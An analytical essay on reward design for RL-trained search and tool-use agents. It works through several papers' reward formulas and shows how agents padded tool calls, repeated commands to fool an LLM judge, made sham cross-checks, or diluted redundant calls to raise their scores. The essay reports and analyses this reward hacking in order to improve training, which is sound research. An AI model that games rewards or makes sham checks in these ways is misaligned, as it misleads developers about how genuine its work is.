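Most checks probably confirm what the model already had. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that once a reasoning model has written down a first candidate answer, further reflection mostly repeats it. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where there were fewer wrong answers to correct.

An unchanged correct answer is weak evidence of whether the check was genuine. If the first answer is right 95% of the time and a genuine check corrects half of the errors, it changes the answer on only 2.5% of questions. There is then a 36% chance of seeing no changes in 40 transcripts, which is also what a sham check would produce. If the first answer is right only 60% of the time, the same genuine check changes the answer on 20% of questions, and 40 transcripts without a change would be strong evidence that the checks were sham. The first answer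 in DeepResearcher's single transcript was already right, so the transcript doesn't show whether the check was genuine.

A confirming check can still justify greater confidence, but DeepResearcher can't express that confidence in its final answer, which must be only a word, number or phrase. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) ran a more direct test by altering what the tools returned. DeepResearcher received only the word "content" but wrote that it had found the information.

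## Paying for extra tool calls, with and without a correct answer

An outcome reward teaches an agent to check its answers only if checking raises its score, so some developers reward tool calls directly. Several agents trained this way learned to make calls but made little use of the results. A common remedy is a gated bonus, which rewards tool calls only when the answer is correct. An agent can still earn more, though, by adding unnecessary calls to a correct answer.

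### Rewards that agents gamed

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions using tools such as compound databases and molecular-weight calculators. Each question comes with a reference list of the calls it requires, 3.15 on average. One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. It did not penalize extra calls or depend on the final answer.

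After 100 training steps, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, and 97% of the time it ran out of budget before answering. Its recall of the required tools had risen from 86% to 98%, but its precision, the share of its calls that were to required tools, had fallen from 85% to 20%.

About half of the calls used a tool that the agent had already used on the same question. An agent sometimes needs to reuse a tool, for example to look up a second compound or correct a failed call. Dariani and colleagues show one attempt in which the agent misspells the name of an input, reads the error message and repeats the call correctly. But agents trained on better rewards reused a tool in less than 4% of their calls, so most of the repeats were probably unnecessary.

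The better rewards used an F1 score, which combines recall with precision. With the version that also checks arguments, the agent made 3.06 calls per question, with 94% precision and 90% recall, and always answered within its budget. This reward also ignored the final answer, so the agent presumably learned to stop because unnecessary calls lowered its score.

The precision term would also discourage a genuine check. Suppose a question requires three calls and the agent adds a fourth to confirm the result with another tool. Recall stays at 1, but precision drops to 0.75 and F1 to 0.857. On Dariani and colleagues' scale of −1 to 1, the reward falls from 1 to about 0.71.

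*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes the same weakness in recall rewards and adds a penalty for calls beyond the reference number. The designer can allow some extra calls before the penalty begins, which could leave room for a check. However, both remedies need a reference list of calls, which questions for the open web rarely have.

Penalizing tool calls can cause the opposite problem, too few calls. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model for reasoning about scientific images whose original reward gave a perfect tool score for making no calls, and the model stopped using tools. The revised reward adds a bonus for using a tool at least once, and its tool score is zero for no calls, highest for one call and lower for two or more. This ended the collapse in tool use, but a second call to check the first would still lower the tool score.

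Agents can also game a reward when a language model judges whether they have done enough. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) divided programming tasks into stages, such as reproducing a bug and testing a fix, and rewarded the agent for completing each one. A language model judged some of the conditions. One condition calls for repeated attempts at a fix, and Wang and colleagues point out that an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times.

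They present that example as a possibility, but they measured the broader behaviour. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps, with and without penalties for empty or repetitive commands. Without the penalties, the agent produced 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with penalties. It learned to print fixed text and to repeat commands that only read files. With the penalties, almost none of this behaviour remained.

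The agent trained without penalties solved 49.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. The other agent solved 56.0%, and the untrained model solved 44.0%. The first agent therefore improved while gaming the reward, so a developer watching only its accuracy could have missed the problem.

The penalties apply to individual steps. One rule flags the third consecutive run of the same command, and another flags a command that the agent repeats within a stage without having changed anything. A flagged step receives at most −1, the reward for a failed task, even if the agent later succeeds. The agent earns nothing extra for avoiding a flag, so it can't exploit the rules for more reward. But the penalties and stage rewards apply only when no attempt in a group succeeds or at least three quarters do. In other groups, the reward depends only on the outcome.

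Repeating a test on unchanged code is usually a sham check, because the result will be the same unless the test is unreliable. A rule against exact repetition would also catch DeepResearcher's repeated query about Luanda, but a search agent could evade the rule by changing a word.

### Paying only when the answer is correct

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a training run in which the reward included separate bonuses for desired behaviour. By step 1,302, the reward was still rising while accuracy was falling. The guide argues that adjusting the size of the bonuses only moves the problem, because the model can still earn them without answering correctly. It recommends a gate that gives the bonuses only when the answer is correct.

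If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $B$ is the bonus for tool calls, the two designs are:

$$R_{\text{ungated}} = C + B \qquad R_{\text{gated}} = C\,(1 + B)$$

The gate removes the bonus from groups in which every answer is wrong, where an ungated bonus would be the only training signal.

The gate does less to favour genuine checks over sham ones. When both kinds of check earn an ungated bonus, as in the Hermes environment, the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer genuine checks. With a gate, a genuine check that raises accuracy by three percentage points also makes the agent three points more likely to receive the bonus. If the bonus is 0.1, the expected gain from a genuine check rises from 0.030 to 0.033, which is unlikely to justify much extra work.

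Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before deciding. A correct judgment earns a reward of 1, and choosing the right tool adds 0.5, but only if the judgment is correct. Because the bonus is for the choice of tool, a second search in the same place wouldn't necessarily increase the reward.

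Hu and colleagues tried removing each part of this reward. Without the gate, a wrong judgment could earn up to 0.5 for tool choice, and the model searched excessively during training and evaluation. With only the outcome reward, it avoided its tools, wrote shorter responses and performed noticeably worse. These results support both the bonus and the gate, but Hu and colleagues don't report either version's number of calls or accuracy.

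With the gate in place, two weights on tool choice, one double the other, gave average accuracies of 89.60% and 86.90%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the size of the bonus seemed to matter less than the condition attached to it.

### A gated bonus that raised tool use but barely raised accuracy

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested a gated bonus more directly. They trained a model to answer questions about the positions of objects in photographs, such as which of two things a person is facing. The model's only tool enlarges part of the photograph. The bonus, taken from an earlier system, DeepEyes, goes to correct answers that used the tool at least once. All the versions below started from the same model, which used the tool in about 20% of its attempts.

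| Training | Attempts using the tool at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Outcome reward | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Outcome reward and gated bonus | 100% | 59.9% |
| Outcome reward and encouragement to vary | about 3% | 62.9% |

The bonus made the model use the tool every time, but accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with the outcome reward alone. On a separate test of depth perception, the model with the bonus scored 74.5%, compared with 76.7% for the model without it and 77.6% before this training.

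This is partly because the extra calls brought in little new evidence. At step 40, the model with the bonus enlarged about three times as many regions per question as the model without it, but the regions it chose across different attempts overlapped about as much. The average overlap was 0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without it, where 1 means identical regions.

The tool still had some value during training, since banning it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The most accurate version had a training term that kept the model's wording and choices varied, and its enlarged regions overlapped less (0.494). With the same term but no tool, accuracy was only 57.8%. Kim and colleagues conclude that early use of the tool helps the model learn if the model uses it to look in different places, even if it later stops using the tool.

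They saw a similar pattern with medical images and a wider set of tools, where accuracy was 46.3% with the outcome reward, 47.2% with the tool bonus and 48.8% with encouragement to vary. They also tried an ungated bonus that shrinks as tool use approaches a target, and its results followed the same trend as those of the gated one.

An extra web search could be more useful than enlarging a photograph, because a second website may contain facts that the first one lacks, whereas the model has already seen the whole picture. But the experiment shows that giving the bonus only for correct answers can't ensure that the extra call is useful, because a correct answer earns the bonus whether or not the call contributed to it.

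### DeepDiver's reward for searching

The gate can also depend on how the other rollouts in the group performed. In *Pangu DeepDiver*, Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with 7 billion parameters on the open web, using groups of 14 rollouts. A correct answer that used search earns an extra 1.0, but only if no rollout in the group answered correctly without searching. The agent therefore gets no bonus for searching on a question it could have answered from memory. The bonus is the same whether the agent searched once or several times.

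Under group normalisation, this bonus has almost no effect. Whenever the condition holds, every correct rollout in the group has used search, so every correct rollout receives the same extra reward. If 3 of the 14 are correct, their rewards rise from 1 to 2 while the others stay at 0. The standard deviation doubles as well, and the advantages are the same as before:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{11}{3}} \approx 1.91 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{3}{11}} \approx -0.52$$

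The bonus can increase the weight of correctness relative to other parts of the reward, such as correct formatting. It gives searching no further advantage over answering from memory, because the outcome reward already favours rollouts that searched.

DeepDiver did learn to search more. On WebPuzzle, a set of difficult web questions, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.85 rounds of searching after supervised training and 2.51 after reinforcement learning, while its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 37.6%. Each round can contain up to five queries. The outcome reward is a more likely cause than the search bonus, since the bonus hardly changes the advantages. In their reward experiments, Shi and colleagues compared lenient with strict grading, but didn't test training with and without the bonus.

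Switching to a strict grader at step 80 raised WebPuzzle accuracy from 29.1% to 37.6%, while continuing with the lenient grader for another 40 steps brought almost no improvement. The lenient grader accepted any answer that scored at least 6 out of 10, so an agent may have had little to gain from correcting a nearly right answer.

Shi and colleagues also used GPT-4o to count passages in which the agent verified facts or filtered out unreliable material. On an English translation of WebPuzzle, DeepDiver averaged 1.72 such passages per attempt and DeepResearcher 0.32. However, DeepDiver was first trained on examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and may have learned to do this from them. The count also doesn't show whether any check could have changed an answer.

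The agent that searched more wasn't consistently more accurate. On the translated WebPuzzle questions, DeepDiver made 14.7 queries per question and answered 26.1% correctly, while DeepResearcher made 7.5 and answered 15.0% correctly. On a sample from FRAMES, DeepDiver again made about twice as many queries (14.2 versus 7.2) but was slightly less accurate (32.0% versus 33.6%). The two agents had different training data, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the extra searches.

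### LexiHorizon's payment for each call

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, pay for every call up to a limit. They wanted an agent that keeps trying when a search engine misses a relevant page because the query uses the wrong name or wording. A language model grades each answer $y$ as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With $N$ tool calls, the accuracy reward and the bonus are:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = 0.9\,y \qquad R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005N,\; 0.15)\; R_{\text{acc}}$$

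A fully correct answer earns a bonus of 0.0045 for each tool call, up to 30 calls. A wrong answer earns no bonus. The bonus also can't make a worse answer score higher than a better one. With 30 calls, an answer graded 0.75 scores 0.776, while a fully correct answer with two calls scores 0.909.

Among equally good answers, though, the ranking depends on the number of calls. Suppose four fully correct rollouts with no penalties make 2, 2, 10 and 30 calls. Their mean reward is 0.9495 and the standard deviation is about 0.0515.

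| Calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.909 | −0.79 |
| 2 | 0.909 | −0.79 |
| 10 | 0.945 | −0.09 |
| 30 | 1.035 | +1.66 |

Training therefore makes the 30-call rollout more likely and the other three less likely, although all four gave the right answer. If two calls were enough, the agent is learning to make 28 unnecessary calls. LexiHorizon uses groups of 16 and a variant of GRPO, but it computes advantages in the same way.

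Because every answer in this group has the same grade and no rollout exceeds 30 calls, the formula for the advantage reduces to:

$$A_i = \frac{N_i - \text{mean}(N)}{\text{std}(N)}$$

The factor of 0.005 cancels, as the size of a bonus does whenever nothing else varies within the group. The grade cancels too, so four answers graded only 0.25, with the same numbers of calls, would receive these same advantages. Because the gate allows the bonus for any grade above zero, the agent can learn to pad mostly wrong answers with extra calls.

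Correctness still affects the advantages most when some rollouts fail. If two rollouts are fully correct, one with 2 calls and the other with 30, and two are wrong, the advantages are about +0.87, +1.12, −1.00 and −1.00. But as the agent improves, more groups contain only correct answers, and the number of calls determines more of the updates.

LexiHorizon also limits the total reward, but Nong and colleagues don't give the limit. The example assumes a limit of at least 1.035. If it were 1, a fully correct answer would reach it at 23 calls. The advantages would then be about −0.85, −0.85, +0.11 and +1.59, so the longest rollout would still have by far the largest advantage.

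### How much accuracy the bonus can cost

An agent that maximises this reward would accept some loss of accuracy to collect the bonus. Suppose every answer is either fully correct or wrong, and the agent can make 2 calls or 30. With the gated bonus, 30 calls give a higher expected reward if the agent's accuracy is more than 1.01/1.15, or about 88%, of its accuracy with 2 calls. With an ungated bonus of the same size, 30 calls would give a higher expected reward if accuracy fell by less than 14 percentage points, whatever the starting accuracy.

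| Accuracy with 2 calls | Lowest accuracy at which 30 calls pay, ungated | Lowest accuracy at which 30 calls pay, gated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 36% | 43.9% |
| 80% | 66% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 81% | 83.4% |

The gate removes most of the incentive to give up accuracy to make more calls on hard questions, but little of it on easy ones. An agent that is right 95% of the time with 2 calls would still get a higher reward by making 30 calls, even if its accuracy fell to 84%.

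Nong and colleagues subtract 0.05 for each repetition the software detects, up to a total of 0.5. One repetition cancels what a fully correct answer gains from about 11 calls. Two would reduce the 30-call rollout's score to 0.935, below the 10-call rollout's score. The penalty should therefore discourage obvious copying.

Reworded queries are harder to deal with because a useful query and a padding query may look alike. LexiHorizon is designed for searches in which a different name or phrase can find a page the first query missed, so a stricter penalty on similar queries could suppress the persistence the bonus is meant to encourage.

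### What LexiHorizon's results show about the bonus

The trained model, which has 9 billion parameters, outperformed its starting model on all three benchmarks. It also beat a model three times its size on two of them.

| Model | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| Larger model, Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0% | 39.4% | 31.0% |
| LexiHorizon-9B | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
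| LexiHorizon-9B, half the context | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
| LexiHorizon-9B, all tool results kept | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the bonus, because Nong and colleagues didn't train a version without it. The last two rows change how much text the model can hold and whether it keeps old tool results, and a further test restarts very long attempts. The bonus could have helped the agent learn to persist, or the other changes could account for the whole improvement.

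In tests, the finished agent averaged 54.9 calls per question, far above the 30 at which the bonus stops growing. The version that kept all its tool results averaged 29.5 calls, despite training with the same bonus. The bonus therefore can't explain the difference, and it doesn't directly reward calls beyond the 30th. If every rollout in a group makes at least 30 calls, the bonus multiplies every score by 1.15 and has no effect on the advantages. The bonus probably had the most influence earlier in training, when more rollouts were below the limit.

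Long searches can also make it harder to compare sources. LexiHorizon keeps only the five most recent tool results in full, so the agent must rely on its earlier reasoning for anything older. Nong and colleagues found 55 attempts in which a deleted result had contained evidence for the answer. The agent's reasoning preserved that evidence in all 23 attempts with 40 calls or fewer, but in only 21 of the 32 longer ones. An agent that makes unnecessary calls may therefore lose the first source before it finds a second to compare with it.

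A lower cap on the bonus would reduce the incentive to pad. If the bonus stopped growing at two calls, all four rollouts in the worked example would score 0.909, and a correct rollout with only one call would score 0.9045. The agent could still earn the full bonus with an irrelevant second query. Fathom-Search uses a more specific limit, crediting one cross-check per claim.

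## Fathom-Search: credit for one cross-check per claim

LexiHorizon's bonus grows with every call, whatever the call is for. Fractal AI Research trained its search agent, Fathom-Search-4B, with a more selective reward. A judge model labels each tool call, and the reward discourages repetition but allows one cross-check of each claim on a second page. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) presents this as a way to control how many calls an agent makes and how it divides them between exploring and verifying.

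The agent has 4 billion parameters and two tools. The first searches the web and returns titles, URLs and extracts. The second takes a URL and a goal, such as finding the year a bridge opened. GPT-4.1-mini then reads the page and returns the evidence relevant to the goal. To cross-check a claim, the agent uses the second tool on a different page with the same goal.

### Repeated calls under an outcome reward

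Singh and colleagues designed the reward to solve a problem with training on correctness alone. The agent first learns the required format and basic tool use, but later its tool calls increase sharply while its training reward and validation performance fall, and it ends up repeating identical calls. They cite *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) for this pattern, which they call reward hacking and blame on an objective that doesn't reward efficiency or varied calls.

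But reward hacking normally raises the reward, and here the reward fell. Unstable training seems a better explanation. GRPO gives every call in a correct rollout the same credit, so it can reinforce useless repeats along with useful calls. Singh and colleagues also describe how text returned by tools can push a model away from its usual patterns. The model then produces malformed output, until whole groups of rollouts fail and provide no training signal.

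Their first training stage, which used a plain reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting, supports this explanation. Under GRPO, the trained agent averaged 9,000 tokens per response and scored 33.8% on WebWalker, a test of navigating websites. Under RAPO, their modified version of GRPO, it averaged 5,000 tokens and scored 39.0%. They attribute GRPO's extra length to redundant tool calls. Both runs used the same reward, so changing the training algorithm was enough to shorten the responses.

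RAPO drops a question once the agent solves it in at least 90% of attempts, and gives more weight to the groups that still provide a signal. It also stores the latest successful rollout for each question. If all five new rollouts fail, the stored one replaces one of them.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes another remedy, a critic model that estimates the expected reward at each point in a rollout and can reduce the credit for repetitive loops. The report also warns that a single final reward may only teach an agent which rollouts were good overall, without separating decisions such as cross-validation from the rest. Fathom's labels are meant to separate such decisions directly.

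### How the judge labels each call

The judge is GPT-4.1, and it chooses from five labels:

| Tool | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Unique | A new query about entities or facts not yet looked up |
| Web search | Redundant | A query very similar to an earlier one, with overlapping results |
| Page query | Exploration | A request for new information |
| Page query | Verification | An existing query put to a new web address, up to $B_v$ times per claim |
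| Page query | Redundant | A repeated query that doesn't qualify as verification |

Singh and colleagues set $B_v$ to 1. If the agent reads on one page that a bridge opened in 1932, checking the date on a second page counts as verification. Checking it on a third page, or on the first page again, counts as redundant.

These labels would catch DeepResearcher's repeated search for oil production in Luanda. They would also catch some rewordings, because the judge compares meanings instead of exact text.

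However, only page queries can count as verification. An agent that needs a source outside its first results may have to search again, and the judge could label that search redundant because it resembles the first. Opening the next URL in the original results requires no new search and counts as verification, even if the page carries a copy of the same report, because the label requires a new URL but not an independent source.

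### Credit for right and wrong answers

The labels change the part of the reward that depends on the answer. In outline, a correct answer starts with a score of 1 and loses some of it for redundant calls:

$$S_{\text{correct}} = 1 - f(\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{redundant calls}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

Here $f$ is a deduction that grows with the redundant share $\rho$. Verification earns nothing directly. It only avoids counting as redundant.

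A wrong answer earns partial credit for calls that were not redundant:

$$S_{\text{wrong}} = 0.2\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{n_{\text{unique}}}{8}\right) + 0.2\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{n_{\text{explore}} + n_{\text{verify}}}{16}\right)$$

Each unique search is worth 0.025, up to eight searches, and each exploration or verification is worth 0.0125, up to sixteen page queries. An agent that answers wrongly therefore needs 24 useful-looking calls to get the full 0.4, which fits the stated aim of extending searches beyond 20 calls.

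Verification earns direct credit only when the answer is wrong, which is almost the opposite of a gated bonus. This design is useful when every rollout fails, because an agent that explored widely still earns more partial credit than one that repeated a single query, and the wider search may eventually find the answer.

It also rewards sham checks, because the agent gets credit for a cross-check even if it ignores what the page contains. Suppose all five rollouts in a group are wrong, and each makes eight unique searches and explores four pages. Each scores 0.25. If one also checks its four claims on four new pages, it scores 0.30. Its advantage is then +2.0 and the others get −0.5, the same values that a single correct answer among five would produce under the plain reward.

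RAPO's stored rollouts limit the effect. If the agent has solved the question before, a stored success replaces one of the four rollouts without checks. Assuming it scores 1, the stored rollout gets an advantage of about +2.00, the rollout with the checks gets −0.37, and the remaining three get −0.54 each. Training then discourages all the wrong rollouts, but the one with the checks slightly less. On questions the agent has never solved, there is no stored success, so partial credit remains the only signal.

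Partial credit also makes accuracy worth less. A correct answer without redundant calls normally scores 1 more than a wrong one, but only 0.6 more if the wrong one gets the maximum partial credit. A check that improves accuracy by three percentage points would then add 0.018 to the expected score instead of 0.030.

The labels also don't require a call to be relevant. A search about an unrelated person is new, so it could count as unique and earn credit on a wrong rollout. Singh and colleagues don't report that their agent did this, and its accuracy improved during training, so its searches can't all have become irrelevant.

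### Diluting the redundant calls

On correct rollouts, the agent can raise its score without removing any redundant calls. Suppose three of its ten calls are redundant, a share of 0.3. If it then makes five more calls, each to verify a different claim on a new page, the redundant share falls to 3/15, or 0.2, so the deduction shrinks and the reward rises.

| Correct rollout | Calls | Redundant | Redundant share |
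|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| One redundant call removed | 9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Five verifications added | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Five checks added beyond the allowance | 15 | 8 | 0.53 |
| All redundant calls removed | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All redundant calls removed, five verifications added | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's best response to this penalty is to stop repeating calls, which brings the share to zero. But adding five verifications helps more than removing one redundant call, and it may be easier to learn. If four correct rollouts in a group look like the original and the fifth adds the verifications, the fifth gets an advantage of +2.0 and the others get −0.5, no matter how small the deduction is.

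Five explorations would dilute the share just as much, so the effect is not specific to verification. But verification may be the easier way to add calls, because the agent can reuse a question and change only the address. The allowance limits this tactic to one verification per claim. An agent could still get more verifications by asking about smaller claims, such as the year, month and day of an event, if the judge counts them separately.

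Penalizing the number of redundant calls instead of their share would remove the incentive to dilute them with extra calls. Three redundant calls would then incur the same penalty in a rollout of ten calls as in one of fifteen.

The reward works best in the case shown in the last two rows of the table, where a correct rollout contains no redundant calls and verification does not change the score. The precision term in Dariani and colleagues' reward would have penalised the same check as an unnecessary call. Under Fathom's reward, the agent can make one check per claim without penalty, so a genuine check is worthwhile even if it improves accuracy only slightly. The formula does not penalise a sham check either.

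### When two sources disagree

One check per claim is often too few to settle a disagreement. In the earlier example of independent sources that are each right 80% of the time, a second source improved accuracy only if the agent consulted a third when the first two disagreed. With $B_v = 1$, the first page query counts as exploration, the second as verification and the third as redundant, even when the third could resolve a conflict between the first two.

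The agent may still have enough reason to look further. Suppose it has made ten calls, none of them redundant, and two sources disagree. Guessing gives it a 50% chance of being right. Checking a third source raises that to 80% but makes one of its eleven calls redundant. Ignoring partial credit, the expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.73 even if the deduction equals the redundant share of calls, so the outcome part of the reward outweighs the penalty.

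The penalty matters more in groups where every answer is correct. In these groups, a rollout that consulted a third source scores below one that guessed correctly, so training makes the guess more likely. A larger allowance would avoid this, but it would also let the agent add two checks to every undisputed claim. Allowing a third source only when the first two disagree would be more precise, but the judge would then have to label the queries and also compare the pages' contents.

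### What the ablation measured

Singh and colleagues tested the reward in a second training stage. They took the agent that RAPO had produced in the first stage and used RAPO again to train one version with the plain reward and another with the step-level reward. The 5,077 training questions combined their own web questions, mathematics problems and questions that link at least three facts, filtered to be difficult for the first-stage agent.

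| Agent | SimpleQA | FRAMES | WebWalker | Seal0 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 88.1% | 57.2% | 39.0% | 19.8% | 5,000 |
| Second stage, plain reward | 88.2% | 58.2% | 43.2% | 21.6% | 5,500 |
| Second stage, step-level reward | 90.0% | 64.8% | 50.0% | 22.5% | 14,500 |

The step-level reward raised accuracy over the plain reward on all four benchmarks, including by 6.6 points on FRAMES and 6.8 on WebWalker. Responses were also 2.6 times as long. This is good evidence that the complete reward helped a small agent use longer searches productively.

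It is much weaker evidence about verification, because every part of the reward changed at once. The new version added a penalty for redundancy, partial credit for unique searches and for exploration, and special treatment for verification. Any of these could account for the improvement. The second-stage questions were difficult, so wrong rollouts were probably common, and partial credit may have produced much of the improvement. An agent that is right 20% of the time would get all five answers in a group wrong about a third of the time.

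Singh and colleagues report that the plain version's responses stopped growing before reaching 6,000 tokens. They blame RAPO's stored rollouts, which prevent collapse but tie training to earlier, predictable successes, making it harder for the agent to learn longer searches. Part of the step-level reward's advantage may therefore come from overcoming a limit that RAPO imposed. The step-level reward was motivated by runaway repetition, but the plain reward didn't lead to that in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that the step-level reward fixes it.

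Of the four benchmarks, Seal0 is the most relevant to cross-checking, because its questions tend to produce conflicting or unhelpful search results. The score there rose by only 0.9 points, which is one more correct answer out of 111 questions (25 instead of 24). A test this small could easily miss a real improvement of five points, but the result gives no sign that the agent became better at resolving conflicts.

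Jayadas and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison of rewards, for R1-Searcher, used a single random seed. Singh and colleagues also report only one figure for each benchmark, with no range across repeated runs. The lack of a range matters little for a gain of almost seven points, but it makes a gain of one question hard to interpret.

The most useful missing experiment would vary $B_v$ alone. Setting it to 0 would treat every cross-check as redundant, and setting it to 2 would allow a third source. The workshop paper *Fathom-Search-4B* says the reward allows explicit control over "cross-source verification depth", but Singh and colleagues tested only one value. Their tool-use plot separates unique calls from redundant ones, so it doesn't show how many calls were verifications.

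The training questions may also have given the model few chances to learn from conflicting sources. To build their web dataset, Singh and colleagues kept a question only if two search-enabled models, o3 and o4-mini, found the same correct answer and GPT-4o failed without search. This makes the reference answers more reliable and removes many questions that a model could answer from memory. But it probably favours questions on which web sources agree, where a second source rarely changes the answer.

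### Trusting the judge's labels

The reward is only as reliable as GPT-4.1's labels. GPT-4.1 has to judge whether two queries concern the same claim, and a small difference in wording could lead it to label a redundant query as exploration. During training, the agent could learn to use whichever wordings receive the better label. Singh and colleagues do not report checking GPT-4.1's labels against human ones.

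*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers for another search-agent reward. The judge checks whether an answer identifies the intermediate people, places or things in a question and supports the links between them with citations. On ten rollouts, it agreed with the reviewers on 97.7% of 128 identifications and 95.1% of 164 citation checks. Those rollouts came from a model that had been trained only on demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how the judge would perform after an agent had trained against it. Fathom's labels also require a different kind of judgment, so the same accuracy may not carry over.

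Outsiders would have trouble checking Fathom's judge. Ecosyste.ms' *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025), a copy of the project's introductory file, lists the trained models, datasets, search server and evaluation scripts as part of the release, but does not mention the reward code or the judge's instructions.

Even a perfect label would not show whether the agent used the second page. *Rufus-Air* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in a simpler rule, which gives a search agent a positive reward only if it makes at least two successful tool calls. An agent can satisfy that rule with incidental calls and then answer from memory, so the developers check the transcripts for such cases.

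Some later rewards examine the evidence instead of the type of call. The verifier in *STAMP* (2026) checks whether the contents of the cited pages support each person, place or thing that the agent had to identify. *EG-GRPO* (2026) also uses a judge model to verify evidence at individual steps. Such a check can reject a new page unrelated to the claim, which Fathom's verification label might accept. However, STAMP's verifier needs the correct intermediate answers for every training question, while Fathom's labels need only the agent's own calls.

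## Efficiency penalties: what happens to the second check when calls cost reward

Fathom-Search's reward lets an agent cross-check each claim once without penalty. Other developers make no such exception and lower the reward as the number of tool calls rises, because calls take time and money and training only on correctness does nothing to limit them. This efficiency penalty discourages padding, but it also penalizes genuine second checks, since they require extra calls too.

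### OTC-PO and the fewest calls that worked

The best-known penalty of this kind comes from Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC-PO), a method Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) present in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. They assume that each question has an optimal number of calls for a given model, which is the fewest with which that model can answer it correctly.

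Nobody knows this number in advance, so the GRPO version estimates it from the rollouts. It takes the correct rollouts in a group, finds the one with the fewest calls and uses that count as the optimum, $n$. If a later group contains a correct rollout with even fewer calls, $n$ drops to the new minimum. A rollout with $m$ calls then earns

$$R = C \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n = 0,\ m = 0 \\ \cos\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0,\ m > 0 \\ \sin\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0 \end{cases}$$

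where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constant $c$ sets how quickly the reward falls, and it is 4 in the search experiments. Because the efficiency term multiplies correctness, a wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it took. When Wang and colleagues added the two terms instead, the model collected reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

A correct rollout with one call more than the minimum loses the following:

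| Fewest calls that worked | Calls made | Reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.866 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.866 | 13.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.951 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.975 | 2.5% |

The loss is largest on simple questions, where one search is enough to find an answer and a second would only confirm it. The Hermes environment, by comparison, does not penalize the first five turns.

### Why a confirming call counts as waste

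If a call only confirms a right answer, the agent could have skipped it and still been right. A target based on the fewest calls that lead to a right answer therefore counts every such call as excess, even though the agent can learn whether the call was needed only by making it.

Suppose one search finds the right answer on 80% of questions and always fails on the other 20%. A second search corrects half of those errors and never spoils a right answer, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Where one search is enough, $n$ is 1 and an agent that checks earns 0.866. Where only the second search succeeds, $n$ is 2 and the agent earns the full reward. The expected rewards are:

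$$\text{stop: } 0.8 \qquad \text{check: } 0.8 \times 0.866 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.793$$

An agent that maximises its reward would skip the second check and lose ten percentage points of accuracy. If the first search gives the right answer on more than about 88% of questions, even a check that corrects every error lowers the expected reward.

GRPO's normalisation makes this worse. If four rollouts in a group of five search once and the fifth also checks, the rewards on a question where one search is enough are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.866, and the rollout with the check gets an advantage of −2.0. When only the rollout with the check succeeds, its advantage is +2.0. The small loss therefore counts as much as the large gain, and in this example it occurs on eight times as many questions. With a plain outcome reward, the all-correct groups would have provided no signal, and training would have favoured checking.

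In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) call this problem sign reversal. Once every rollout in a group is correct, those with more calls than average get negative advantages. They calculate separate advantages for correctness and efficiency, and limit the efficiency advantage to slightly less than the correctness advantage plus a small constant. In an all-correct group the correctness advantage is zero, so only the constant remains and an extra call can lower a rollout's advantage only slightly.

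Wang and colleagues argue that their reward preserves accuracy, adapting an argument from earlier work on making models reason efficiently. The argument applies to an ideal model that answers every question correctly. Such a model would make a second call only when a question needed one, so it would never have to trade accuracy for fewer calls.

The estimate of $n$ can also be wrong in either direction. Fang and Sun object that the minimum in a small sample may be too high, which leaves redundant calls unpunished. But a lucky rollout can make it too low. If a single search answers a question correctly only 20% of the time, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five single-search rollouts succeeds. That success sets $n$ to 1, and because the method keeps the lowest value it has seen, two-search rollouts lose reward on that question from then on, even though they are more reliable.

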